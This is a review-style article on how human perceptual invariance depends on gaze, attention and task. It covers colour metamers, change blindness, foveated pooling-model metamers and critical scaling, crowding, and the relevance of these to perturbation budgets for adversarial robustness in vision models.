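# How human perceptual invariance varies with gaze, attention and task, and what vision models should match

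## What does it mean for two images to look the same to a person?

Human vision discards much of what reaches the eye. Two photographs can differ in thousands of pixels and still look alike, and people recognise a friend's face as easily in shade as in sunlight. An *invariance* is a change in the input that leaves a system's response unchanged. Whether a change is an invariance depends on which response is measured. Moving from sun to shade does not change the name a person gives the friend, but it does change their answer when asked how bright the face looks. Vision scientists study invariances to learn what information the eye and brain keep. Engineers who build computer vision models, programs that label or describe images, study them because they want a model's output to hold steady under changes that make no difference to people.

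### Colour matching

Colour is the best understood case. Light from a surface is a mixture of wavelengths, and the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, samples that mixture with three classes of cone cell, which respond best to long, middle and short wavelengths. A single cone cannot distinguish colours on its own. As *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* explains, a photoreceptor weights the incoming light by its own sensitivity at each wavelength and sums the result into one number. A light at the wavelength where the cone is most sensitive therefore produces the same output as a light twice as strong at a wavelength where the cone is half as sensitive, and the two cannot be told apart from that output.

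Colour vision relies on the responses of three types of cone. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* (Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of light at 580 nanometres, which looks yellow, and a suitably balanced mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres, which looks exactly the same. The two spectra differ but produce the same cone responses, so no later stage of the brain can tell the two lights apart.

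*Metamers* are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart under stated viewing conditions. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Isaac Newton and the word to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Scientists inferred from color-matching experiments that vision reduces every spectrum to three dimensions, more than a century before physiologists found the three cone classes.

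The same reasoning applies to spatial detail. If two images produce identical responses in every cell at some stage of vision, they produce identical responses at every later stage. Information theorists call this principle the data-processing inequality. Feedback from later stages cannot restore the difference, because it carries no further information about the image.

Even colour matches depend on the viewer and the viewing conditions. *Deriving the cone fundamentals* notes that the lens and the pigment over the central retina differ between people, and that the lens absorbs more light with age. A mixture that matches for one person may therefore not quite match for another. Lighting also affects matches, so fabric and paint that match in the shop can clash at home. Morimoto and colleagues simulated 20,132 real surface colours under measured natural lighting and looked for pairs that matched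 at one surface tilt. In outdoor scenes, 88.5% of those pairs became distinguishable at some other tilt. A person who can move may therefore see a difference that the cones miss in one glance under one light.

### One photograph, three kinds of sameness

A photograph shows a brown dog on a lawn, with a blue wall behind it and a red ball by its paws. A person can treat an altered copy as the same picture in three different senses.

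The copy is *indistinguishable* from the original when the person cannot detect the difference even when trying to. If an experimenter scrambles the blades of grass at the far edge of the lawn but keeps the general texture of each patch, a viewer who keeps looking at the dog's nose and sees each version for a fifth of a second may do no better than chance at telling the versions apart. Broderick and colleagues made similar images with pooling models, which average image features over regions that widen towards the edge of view. The images differed greatly from the originals pixel by pixel, but when the regions were small enough, most viewers could not tell the two apart while looking at the centre. Anyone who looked straight at an altered part could easily see the change.

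A difference is *unnoticed* when the viewer could have detected it but did not. If the wall drifts from blue to green over sixteen seconds, a viewer who knew about the change would see it, because nothing hides it, but viewers usually miss changes like this. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) used short videos in which a large central area slowly changed colour, a kind of change that viewers rarely report. Viewers can also miss a sudden change if a blank screen covers the moment it happens. In the flicker task, where the two versions alternate with blanks between them, people who are actively searching often need ten seconds or more to find the difference, according to *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*.

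Finally, a change is *same-label* when the viewer clearly sees it but still gives the image the same category. For example, viewers can easily tell a black-and-white or very grainy copy of the photograph from the original, but they would still call it "dog".

If a viewer can't tell two images apart, that viewer will always give them the same label under the same conditions. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) depicts the metamers of an image as a small set inside the larger set of images that people put in the same class. But viewers can also miss changes that alter the label. If someone swaps a red ball for a red apple while the screen is blank, the viewer may miss the swap yet correctly say "apple" when asked to name the object. So failing to notice a change is poor evidence that the change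 left the label the same.

### Gaze and attention

The viewer missed the scrambled grass because of where they were looking. Sharp vision depends on the *fovea*, a small region at the centre of the retina that covers only a few degrees of the visual field. A thumb held at arm's length is about two degrees wide. *Eccentricity* is the distance of a point from the centre of gaze, also measured in degrees. When the viewer looks at the dog's nose, the nose has an eccentricity of zero and the edge of a large photograph might be at 15° or more.

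Cone density drops more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees of vision, as Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) report in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, and the visual cortex devotes a disproportionate share of its area to the centre. In *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina*, young adults needed symbols about eight times larger at 15° from the centre of gaze than at 2.5°. Cone density falls by only about half over that range, too little to explain the decline in acuity, so processing beyond the cones must contribute. Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020), in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, describe peripheral vision as more like texture than a simple blur, with summary properties still available but the shapes and positions of individual objects uncertain. People are mostly unaware of these limits,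 and the whole scene seems detailed to them, partly because they can look at any part of it when they want to.

Attention is separate from gaze. People often attend to an object by turning their eyes to it, which psychologists call overt attention. They can also look at one object while attending to another, which is called covert attention. Drivers do this when they watch the road ahead and keep track of a cyclist at the side. According to *Frequency-dependent modulation of foveal contrast sensitivity by fine-scale exogenously triggered attention*, a voluntary shift of covert attention takes roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds and can last, while a sudden flash draws attention faster but only briefly. This timing matters for experiments because many show an image for 200 milliseconds or less.

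The *observer conditions* of a judgment are the person's gaze position, viewing time, attention, task and instructions. Changing any of them may change the person's answer about the same two pictures.

### Tasks, guessing and sensitivity

In a *discrimination* task, people say whether or where two images differ. Broderick and colleagues showed one image for 200 milliseconds, a grey screen for 500, and then a second image in which either the left or the right half had changed. Viewers said which half. Someone who saw no difference would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The success rate from guessing is called *chance performance*. In a *categorisation* task, people name what an image shows. Feather and colleagues asked viewers to choose among 16 object categories, so chance was about 6%.

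Feather and colleagues asked people to categorise images because discrimination is a stricter test. Their stimuli were *model metamers*, images synthesised to produce the same activations as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of a model. A person who compares two images can use any difference that any part of the visual system registers, including differences with no bearing on what the object is. Most of the models had learned only a single task, so a model could have the right invariances for recognising dogs and still fail if people had to find its metamers indistinguishable from the originals. If people can't even recognise a model metamer, they could certainly tell it from the photograph.

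Percentages alone can mislead, because people differ in how ready they are to say "yes, I saw something". Signal detection theory separates that readiness from *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here H is the hit rate, the share of trials with a difference in which people report one, and FA is the false alarm rate, the share of trials without a difference in which people report one. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means no sensitivity. With a hit rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 7.3%, d′ is about 2.0. A more cautious group with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms would also score about 2.0, although its hit rate alone would make it look much less sensitive.

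Those 71% and 7.3% rates come from *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), which used the method to test what people retain of things they say they missed. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the last trial an unexpected red line appeared off to one side, and 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose correctly, against a chance rate of 50%, for a d′ of about 0.5. So a report of not noticing the line doesn't establish that the person couldn't tell where it was. Each person contributed only one such trial, so the result describes the group and can't show that every individual kept some trace of the line.

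### Information lost and information unused

A difference between two images may have no effect on what a person says because the visual system has discarded it, as the cones discard the difference between two matching yellows. The information may also still be there, but the person does not use it, or random variation in the responses of nerve cells swamps it.

In the *uniformity illusion*, people stare at the centre of a grid of small striped patches. The central patches share one tilt and the outer ones vary, but after a while the whole grid can seem to share the central tilt. Suárez-Pinilla, Seth and Roseboom (2018), in *The Illusion of Uniformity Does Not Depend on the Primary Visual Cortex*, gave one outer patch the opposite tilt to the centre and then tested that spot for an aftereffect, the tendency of later patterns to look tilted away from an earlier tilt. The aftereffect depended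 on the patch's real tilt, which participants had often not seen, rather than the illusory one. When the experimenters made the grid physically uniform for the same stretches of time, the aftereffect shifted towards what the uniform tilt would produce. The study had only 23 usable participants and its statistical support is moderate, but it suggests that the early stages of vision continued to register a tilt that people no longer saw.

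Broderick and colleagues point out that when a stage of vision discards information outright, sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. With noise, transitivity can fail because a long series of steps, each too small to detect, can add up to a difference anyone would see.

The distinction matters because only discarded information must stay missing whatever the task. With gaze and lighting fixed, no instruction, reward or effort of attention will let a person tell apart two lights that produce the same cone responses. An unused difference may become noticeable when someone asks the right question, as the red line did, and a faint difference hidden by noise may become visible with a longer look. Experimenters can therefore show that vision kept a difference by finding a cue or task that brings it back, but failing to find one doesn't prove the difference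 was lost, because they may not have tried the right task.

### Adversarial perturbations and the human standard

In machine learning, an *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input that someone has chosen to make a model err. Let x be the dog photograph as a list of pixel values, y the correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

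The second condition limits the size of the change to a *perturbation budget*, ε (epsilon). Size often means the largest change to any single pixel value. For the small images in a common test set, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers estimate it by running strong attacks and counting the images that the model still labels correctly.

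An early argument for small perturbation budgets relied on image precision rather than human eyesight. An 8-bit image cannot record differences finer than 1/255 of the full range, so, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a classifier should not respond to them. Later budgets exceed that limit. A change of 8/255 is comparable on one perceptual measure to cropping two pixels and resizing, and people can see it on close inspection in a minority of images, as *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) acknowledges. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used changes of 32/255 for one part of their experiment, large enough for viewers to notice but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still give the same label. Researchers have thus used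 the budget as a proxy sometimes for images people cannot tell apart and sometimes for images they would label the same. They also disagree about whether an adversarial change must leave people unaffected.

Engineers had good reasons to measure models against people. Tiny changes to an image could overturn a model's answer but seemed not to affect a person's. It is also hard to say what makes an altered picture a picture of a dog except that people call it one, so Elsayed and colleagues counted a model's answer as wrong when it differed from the label people gave the unaltered image. They added that if human vision resists these attacks, such resistance must be possible. A fixed limit on changes to pixel values was a convenient substitute for human judgment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges that such limits are imperfect models of human perception but defends them as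 mathematically explicit.

But a fixed limit on pixel changes doesn't account for where the viewer is looking, for how long, or what task they have been given. The scrambled grass would exceed almost any such limit, yet a viewer looking at the dog's nose wouldn't notice it. The same viewer would notice it if they glanced at the lawn, but would answer "dog" in both cases. If whether two images look the same depends on these conditions, under which conditions should a model match human judgments?

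## How does what people cannot tell apart change from the centre of gaze to the edge?

Someone looking at a dog's nose in a photograph will miss large changes to the grass at the edge, but would spot a much smaller change to the whiskers. Vision scientists want to predict which altered copies of a photograph will look the same as the original for a given gaze position. Many use pooling models, which average the image features in each region and discard their arrangement. If human vision does something similar, the size of its regions determines how much of a picture can change without the viewer noticing.

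### How a pooling model works

The program first applies a set of filters to the image, each of which responds to edges and stripes of one tilt and one width. A fence rail and a blade of grass therefore activate different filters. Applying a filter at every position gives a map of where that kind of pattern occurs. Modellers chose these filters because cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to patterns in a similar way. Broderick and colleagues used four tilts and six widths.

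The next step is to compute statistics. The simplest statistic is luminance, the intensity of the light, which needs no filters. *Spectral energy* is the squared strength of a filter's response. It measures how much pattern of a given tilt and width there is, but not exactly where the light and dark bars fall. The richest models use texture statistics, which also record which patterns occur together. According to *Demystifying visual awareness*, the program multiplies pairs of maps point by point and averages the products. If the horizontal and vertical maps have a high average product, the two patterns tend to occur in the same places, as they do at corners.

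The program takes each average within a window, and the width of the window depends on its distance from the centre of gaze:

window diameter = s × eccentricity

The number s is the *scaling*. At a scaling of 0.5, a window centred 10° from the point of gaze is 5° wide, and a window at 20° is 10° wide. At a scaling of 0.1, those widths fall to 1° and 2°. The windows overlap, and in most of these models they are about twice as long in the direction away from the centre of gaze as in the perpendicular direction. Because area grows with the square of diameter, halving the scaling roughly quadruples the number of windows needed to cover the image.

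Finally, the program makes a new image with the same averages. It usually starts from white noise, in which every pixel has a random value. It compares the averages of the noise with those of the photograph, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. Broderick and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds of adjustment for luminance and 15,000 for energy. Their most finely matched luminance images took 14 days each. The finished image, called a model metamer, has the same averages as the photograph in each window, but its pixels are otherwise close to random.

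Suppose a window contains four pixels with brightnesses 2, 4, 6 and 8, which average 5. A luminance model matches only the average, so 8, 2, 6, 4 is a metamer of the original, and so is 5, 5, 5, 5, which amounts to a blurred copy. The flat version isn't a metamer for an energy model, because it contains no pattern. Adding statistics therefore shrinks the set of metamers, and widening the windows enlarges it. When windows are wide, several objects near the edge of the picture can fall inside one window, and the metamer then jumbles their features, as *Efficient Dataflow Modeling of Peripheral Encoding in the Human Visual System* (2021) illustrates.

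### Critical scaling and the link to brain areas

People can't tell a pooling model's images apart if its windows are small enough, because with vanishingly small windows the model just copies the photograph. The informative number is therefore the *critical scaling*, the largest scaling at which people still can't tell the model's metamers apart. Above it, the model discards detail that human vision keeps.

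Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli introduced this measurement in 2011. They tested four people with images synthesised from four photographs. On each trial, the viewer looked at the centre of a 26° display and saw one synthesised image for 200 milliseconds, then another made from the same photograph, then a repeat of one of the two. The viewer then said which image had been repeated. Guessing would give 50% correct.

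To find where performance first rose above chance, Freeman and Simoncelli fitted a curve with two unknowns. In the notation that Broderick and colleagues later used, it is

d′(s) = α(1 − s_c²/s²) for s > s_c, and d′(s) = 0 otherwise

Here s_c is the critical scaling and α is the sensitivity the viewer approaches as the windows become very large. At twice the critical scaling, sensitivity is three quarters of α.

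The curve's shape can be derived by assuming that human vision averages over blocks of r pixels, while the model fixes the averages only over larger blocks of m pixels. The small-block averages can then still vary inside each large block, and the expected squared difference between two synthesised images is proportional to 1/r − 1/m, or (1/r)(1 − r/m). A block's pixel count grows with the square of its diameter, so r/m equals s_c²/s².

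Separating the critical scaling, s_c, from α shows whether a change in viewing conditions moves the limit itself or only improves performance beyond it. When Freeman and Simoncelli doubled the viewing time to 400 milliseconds, α generally rose, but they found no statistically significant change in s_c. The same happened when they directed viewers' attention to the part of the image that differed most. With only four viewers, they could have missed a small shift, but the results suggest that the limit is a fixed property of the visual system.

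The critical scaling was 0.26 for a model that pooled spectral energy, as V1 cells might, and 0.48 for one that pooled texture statistics. Freeman and Simoncelli compared these values with the sizes of *receptive fields*, the patches of the visual field to which individual cells respond. Receptive fields also widen with eccentricity, and faster in later brain areas. They combined ten sets of recordings from macaque monkeys and estimated that the ratio of receptive field diameter to eccentricity was 0.21 in V1, 0.46 in the next area, V2, and 0.84 in the later area V4. The texture model's 0.48 was close to the ratio in V2, so they proposed that V2 is where vision discards the arrangement of features and keeps the texture statistics. It was also close to the value in Bouma's law, a rule for how far apart objects in peripheral vision must be to avoid interfering with each other.

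### Comparing a copy with the original

Freeman and Simoncelli's viewers compared synthesised images only with each other and never saw the original photographs during the experiment. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, pointed out that two synthesised images can look the same as each other but different from the original. For example, two patches of white noise with the same average brightness and contrast as a photograph are very hard to tell apart, yet anyone can tell either of them from the photograph.

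Wallis and colleagues therefore ran both comparisons with the 2011 texture model. Eight people saw three images in a row, each for 200 milliseconds, and picked the odd one out, so they would be right one time in three by guessing. A trial ended if an eye tracker detected that the viewer's gaze had moved more than 1.5° from the centre. Ten of the 20 photographs were "scene-like", with buildings, faces, lettering or long edges, and ten were "texture-like", with large areas of grass, gravel or fur.

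At a scaling of about 0.5, every participant distinguished the photographs from their synthesised copies well above chance. The estimated critical scaling was 0.22 for scene-like images and 0.36 for texture-like ones. When people compared two synthesised images, the estimates were 0.28 and 0.37. Both are lower than Freeman and Simoncelli's 0.48, but their margins of error are wide.

The 0.22 is an extrapolation, because the smallest scaling at which the researchers could reliably generate images was 0.25, and people could still distinguish the scene-like copies at that setting. Each of those images took about 35 hours to compute. For the two most demanding photographs, the fitted estimate was about 0.14, but viewers could easily spot even the finest copies, so the true limit for those images may be lower.

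A different model gave a similar gap between the two comparisons. Deza, Jonnalagadda and Eckstein (2017), in *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer*, built metamers by blending image features from a neural network with noise of matching texture, which took about a second per image instead of hours. Three eye-tracked observers had a critical scaling of 0.51 when they compared two synthesised images, and about 0.25 when one of the images was a reference, the photograph passed through the model without added distortion.

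Broderick, Simoncelli and colleagues measured the critical scaling for simpler statistics, using images that covered 53.6 by 42.2°, about twice the width of the 2011 display. Eight trained observers each completed 12,960 trials. When they compared synthesised images with the original photograph, the critical scaling was 0.017 for luminance and 0.065 for spectral energy. When they compared two synthesised energy images made from different white noise, it was 0.252, close to Freeman and Simoncelli's value for the same statistic.

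The table sets these values beside the window each one implies at 10° from the centre of gaze.

| Statistic | Images compared | Critical scaling | Window at 10° | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | Original and copy | 0.017 | 0.17° | Broderick and colleagues |
| Spectral energy | Original and copy | 0.065 | 0.65° | Broderick and colleagues |
| Spectral energy | Two copies | 0.252 | 2.5° | Broderick and colleagues |
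| Spectral energy | Two copies | 0.26 | 2.6° | Freeman and Simoncelli |
| Texture, scene-like images | Original and copy | 0.22 | 2.2° | Wallis and colleagues |
| Texture, texture-like images | Original and copy | 0.36 | 3.6° | Wallis and colleagues |
| Texture | Two copies | 0.48 | 4.8° | Freeman and Simoncelli |

The order of the statistics fits the idea that each stage of vision extracts more complex features than the last and averages them over a wider area. The eye's light-sensitive cells average light over small regions, V1 averages energy over larger ones, and V2 averages texture over still larger ones. Broderick and colleagues used their own data and the earlier texture results to estimate that the sizes of these regions have a ratio of roughly 1:4:12 for luminance, energy and texture.

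The link between specific scaling values and specific brain areas is weaker than it seemed in 2011. The matches to V1 and V2 came from comparing copies with each other. When copies are compared with the original, the energy model's value of 0.065 is less than a third of the V1 estimate, and the texture model's value for scenes is near V1's rather than V2's. Wallis and colleagues argued that a scaling small enough to match the appearance of every scene might be closer to that of cells in the retina, in which case we would learn little from the experiment about what the cortex discards. They allowed that comparing two copies could still help isolate one stage's contribution, and noted that later recordings had shown responses to texture statistics that distinguish V2 cells from V1 cells. Broderick and colleagues say they are not committed to linking their values to specific areas.

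The estimate of how much of the picture vision discards also changes when one of the images being compared is the original. At a scaling of 0.252, the energy model describes an image using 2.6% as many numbers as the image has pixels. At 0.065, it uses 34.7% as many. Both percentages are probably too high, because neighbouring windows overlap and repeat much of the same information, but the gap between them is large.

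### Why the starting image matters

With very wide windows, a luminance metamer made from white noise is just noise with the right average brightness, so two of them look alike however different their pixels are. Broderick and colleagues tested this comparison on only one observer, who was one of the authors, because the task was nearly impossible. That observer scored at chance at every scaling. Comparing metamers with the original image puts the limit at a scaling of 0.017, but a researcher who had only compared metamers with each other might have concluded that people are insensitive to luminance differences over any distance.

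Energy metamers made from noise have a milder version of the same problem. At the largest scaling tested, 1.5, a window 10° from the centre of gaze is 15° wide. People comparing two copies at that scaling approached only 60% correct on average, although anyone could tell either copy from the photograph. The critical scaling of 0.252 is also just below 0.27, the smallest scaling that most observers saw in that comparison, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve as well as on people's answers.

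Part of the explanation may be the way people perceive texture. *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* reports that as patches get larger, people become better at telling different types of texture apart but worse at telling apart two samples of the same type. Averaging over a larger area gives a steadier estimate of the texture type but removes the details that distinguish one sample from another. Two copies made from the same photograph can resemble two samples of the same texture, which would make them hard to tell apart. Memory may also contribute, because viewers must remember one image during a half-second blank before they see the next.

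Starting the synthesis from something other than noise gives a more varied set of metamers. Broderick and colleagues also started from unrelated photographs. Traces of these photographs, such as the lines between tiles or power lines, survived in the finished images, and the observer could use them even while looking at the centre. For two energy copies made from photographs, the critical scaling was 0.114, less than half the value for copies made from noise. For comparisons between an original and its copy, the critical scaling was almost the same with photographs (0.068) as with noise (0.065).

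Both results with photographs as starting images come from one observer, the author who also took the luminance test. This observer's critical scaling was about average where it could be compared with that of the other seven, but their sensitivity to large differences was the highest in the group. Broderick and colleagues expect other people to show the same ordering but not exactly the same numbers.

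In the paper's public reviews, one reviewer asked why Broderick and colleagues had not started from pink noise, whose mix of coarse and fine detail is closer to that of natural photographs. They replied that they had made some test images this way but had collected no judgments of them. The images had fewer visible flaws, so people would find them harder to distinguish from the original, and the estimated critical scaling would rise. Starting from pink noise would therefore suit an engineer who wants to save computing power by drawing less detail away from the viewer's gaze, but not an experiment on what vision discards, because critical scaling requires *all* of a model's metamers to look the same, including those that people are most likely to tell apart.

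Experimenters can show people only a few of those metamers. An image that nobody synthesised might be easy to distinguish at a scaling where people could not tell the tested images apart, so limited sampling tends to inflate estimates of critical scaling. The same applies to the texture results, since neither Freeman and Simoncelli nor Wallis and colleagues started from photographs.

### Does the limit depend on what is in the picture?

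Wallis and colleagues found that critical scaling differed by 0.13 between their texture-like and scene-like images. The true difference probably lies between 0.06 and 0.22 (95% credible interval). This conflicts with the idea that human vision pools the right statistics over windows of fixed size, because the same critical scaling should then work for a field of grass and for a street.

The researchers dealt with two weaknesses in that experiment. First, the synthesis program had matched the statistics of scene-like photographs less closely, which could have made their copies easier to spot. Leaving out the four worst-matched images barely changed the result, with estimates of 0.24 and 0.36. Second, the researchers had sorted the photographs partly by how hard people found them in a pilot study, so some difference between the groups was likely from the start.

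In a second experiment, they chose regions of 389 other photographs by content alone and replaced a circular patch 6° from the centre of gaze with a synthetic texture. Four people, two of them authors, tried to say which of two images contained the altered patch. In texture-like regions, the participants were still close to chance when the patch had a radius of nearly 5° and almost reached the point of gaze. In scene-like regions at the same eccentricity, they readily detected every patch with a radius of about 3.4° or more. On the dog photograph, people might miss a scrambled patch of lawn but would notice a scrambled patch of lettering just as far from the dog's nose.

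Broderick and colleagues, by contrast, found that critical scaling (s_c) varied little across 20 photographs, although performance above that limit, captured by α in the fitted curve, varied a great deal. People comparing a photograph of a llama with its energy metamers never did much better than chance, even with the widest windows, but they did very well with a photograph of New York. Much of the llama picture is soft and cloud-like, as energy metamers tend to be, whereas the edges of buildings depend on light and dark lining up precisely over long distances.

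Wallis and colleagues pooled texture statistics, which people compare over wider areas than energy, and a limit that holds for energy need not hold for texture. They also had less data per photograph, typically four answers per person for each image at each scaling, against 36 for Broderick and colleagues. However, a photograph like the llama is weak evidence that the limit is constant. Performance on it hardly rises above chance, so it gives little information about where the rise begins, and the statistical method used in both studies pulls such uncertain estimates towards the average of the other images.

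Variation between images would not by itself rule out windows of fixed size. Wallis and colleagues made this explicit by defining the scaling of the whole visual system as the smallest critical scaling found for any image:

s_system = min over images I of s_crit(I)

A photograph of smooth fur can look the same after coarse pooling because it has little detail to disturb. The photographs in which people most easily notice the effects of pooling therefore set the maximum window size. On this reading, the fixed-window theory still holds, but covering every image requires windows so small that the model preserves a lot of detail in grass and gravel that people wouldn't notice was missing.

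Deza and colleagues suggested, as a compromise, that the size of a region sets how much distortion people tolerate on average, and its content raises or lowers that tolerance. In skies and grass, distortion can go further before anyone sees it because it mostly changes things that people are insensitive to. Wallis and colleagues prefer the explanation that vision first divides the scene into objects and surfaces, then averages only within them. They found that photographs with more junctions (places where edges meet) tended to have lower critical scalings, but they had only 20 images and looked for this pattern after seeing the results.

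Herrera-Esposito, Coen-Cagli and Gomez-Sena (2021) provide some independent support in *Flexible contextual modulation of naturalistic texture perception in peripheral vision*. They found that cues separating a peripheral texture from its surroundings changed how much the surroundings affected people's perception of it. Their version of a pooling model did not reproduce this effect, though a better one might. For now, eccentricity alone is a poor guide to whether a viewer will see a particular change, and the content of the region can matter at least as much.

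### A metamer needs a gaze position

Every critical scaling above assumes that the viewer is looking at the point on which the model's windows are centred. In an energy metamer with a scaling of 0.065, the windows 10° from the centre of gaze are 0.65° wide, and the pattern inside each one may be scrambled. If the viewer shifts their gaze to 1° from one of those windows, the model's windows at that spot would be only 0.065° wide for the new gaze position. The scrambled region spans about ten of these smaller windows in each direction, and the viewer sees the scrambling at once.

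Whether two images are metamers therefore depends on where the person is looking. Freeman and Simoncelli illustrated this with a page of *Moby-Dick*, from which they made two metamers centred on different letters. In each one, the word at the chosen point is largely intact, while the text further out breaks up into unreadable, letter-like shapes. Someone who reads along the line soon reaches these shapes. The Flatiron Institute's *Foveated Metamers Browser*, an online collection of the images from the Broderick experiment, includes a similar block of text on which readers can try this.

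One of the paper's reviewers doubted that such images should be called metamers, a term used for colours that match because the cones respond to them identically. Broderick and colleagues agreed that their pairs stop matching when the eyes move, but replied that the same is true of colours, because the cones' sensitivity to different wavelengths also changes with eccentricity. They added that tiny pixel differences are not the reason the images match.

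Because what people can tell apart depends on where they look, these experiments show images for only 200 milliseconds, about the time it takes to begin an eye movement. For the same reason, a reviewer criticised Broderick and colleagues for not using an eye tracker. A short display stops people from exploring the picture, but it can't guarantee that they were looking at the centre when it appeared. The researchers accepted this limitation but argued that their observers were practised at holding their gaze still, that estimates were consistent across people, and that their conclusions rest more on the order of the critical scalings than on their exact values. A few stray glances are unlikely to account for the fourfold difference between the critical scalings for luminance and energy, though they could have shifted either value somewhat.

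People normally move their eyes around a scene, and they can tell a copy built for one gaze position from the original once they look elsewhere. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) looked for copies that people would still accept as the original after several glances. They had 45 people look freely around a photograph for one to ten fixations (the pauses between eye movements). The screen then went blank for five seconds while an image generator made a new picture from sharp detail where that person had looked and a blurred version of everything else. The viewer then saw either the new picture or the original for 200 milliseconds and said whether it was the same scene.

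Raina and colleagues call a generated picture a metamer if the viewer answers "same". This is a looser standard than critical scaling, because the viewer relies on memory and might easily see the difference with both pictures in view. Similarity in high-level scene content predicted "same" answers better than similarity in simpler visual features did, at least when the generator had used the places where viewers had chosen to look.

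## Why do surrounding objects hide details, and is that limit fixed?

How well people see a detail away from the centre of gaze depends on what is next to it. Suppose someone looks at a small cross while a letter A appears 10° to the right. If the A is large enough, they can read it easily. If an R and an E then appear close on either side, they may be unable to say what the middle letter is. This is *crowding*, in which nearby objects, called *flankers*, prevent a person from identifying a peripheral object that they could identify alone.

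In *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari (2019) write that people shown an A among other letters may see it in the wrong place, see no A at all, or see letter-like shapes made from parts of several letters. Poor acuity can't be the reason, because the same person can read the same letter in the same place when it is alone. According to *On the contrast dependence of crowding*, flankers (the surrounding objects) make it harder to identify a target's features but not to detect that the target is present.

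Moving the flankers away restores identification. The distance at which this happens, measured from the centre of the target to the centre of a flanker, is the *critical spacing*. In 1970, the vision scientist Herman Bouma reported a rule of thumb that now bears his name:

critical spacing ≈ 0.5 × eccentricity

Under Bouma's law, a letter 5° from the centre of gaze needs about 2.5° of space between it and its neighbours, and a letter at 20° needs about 10°, or five thumb-widths at arm's length. Making all the letters bigger without moving them apart doesn't help. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* describes the law as remarkably general, since it also works for numerals, broken rings, gratings and many other patterns.

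### Crowding as compulsory pooling

The most popular explanation is that peripheral vision pools features, much like the models in the previous section. When one pooling window covers the A and its flankers, the strokes of all three letters contribute to the same averages. The pooling is compulsory, so the viewer can't undo it by trying harder.

In its simplest form, this account predicts that flankers outside the window have no effect and that extra flankers inside it either worsen performance or leave it unchanged. It also predicts that people should judge a whole group better than one member of it. Rosenholtz and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Parkes and co-workers showed people nine small striped patches, some of them tilted, and asked which way the tilt went. The answers fitted a model in which people relied on the average tilt. But Rosenholtz and colleagues point out that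 averaging is also a good strategy for that task, so the result doesn't prove that people had lost information about the individual tilts.

### How much does the limit vary?

Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, made 13 measurements of crowding on each of 50 people. In the peripheral tests, three characters appeared for 150 milliseconds, and the viewer named the middle one while an eye tracker checked their gaze. The researchers found the spacing at which each person was right 70% of the time and fitted a straight line:

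spacing = b × (eccentricity + φ₀)

Here b is the slope, known as the Bouma factor, and φ₀ is a small constant that allows for crowding at the centre of gaze. With the same b and φ₀ for everyone, this line explained 82% of the variance in the logarithm of the spacings. The slope was 0.23, less than half of Bouma's 0.5. Part of the gap comes from differences in method, such as the number of possible letters and the score counted as success. After correcting for these, Kurzawski and colleagues obtained 0.24 for letters to the right of the gaze point, compared with 0.35 from Bouma's own data.

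The slope also depended on where the letters appeared. The table gives the average slope for flankers on a line outward from the gaze point, and the spacing it implies at 10°.

| Position relative to gaze | Bouma factor | Spacing needed at 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.184 | 1.9° |
| Left | 0.237 | 2.4° |
| Below | 0.300 | 3.1° |
| Above | 0.381 | 3.9° |

Flankers at right angles to that outward line interfere over only about half the distance that flankers along it do. For a letter to the right of the gaze point, the flankers at right angles are the neighbours above and below.

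People's overall Bouma factors ranged from 0.20 to 0.38. They varied much more between people than between one person's two testing sessions, so the differences weren't just measurement noise. Sharpness of central vision didn't predict a person's factor. *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* links the differences to the size of V4, one of the later visual areas. When Kurzawski and colleagues added factors for position, direction, font and person to the straight-line model, it explained 94% of the variance.

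Even the straight line is an approximation. In ten participants who were also tested at 20° and 30°, the Bouma factor roughly doubled between 5° and 30°. Testing without an eye tracker can also distort the estimates. A separate group of 100 people tested without one had an average Bouma factor of 0.12 at 5° to the left and right, compared with 0.20 with tracking. Kurzawski and colleagues could reproduce the lower figure by assuming that people often glanced towards where they expected the letters to appear.

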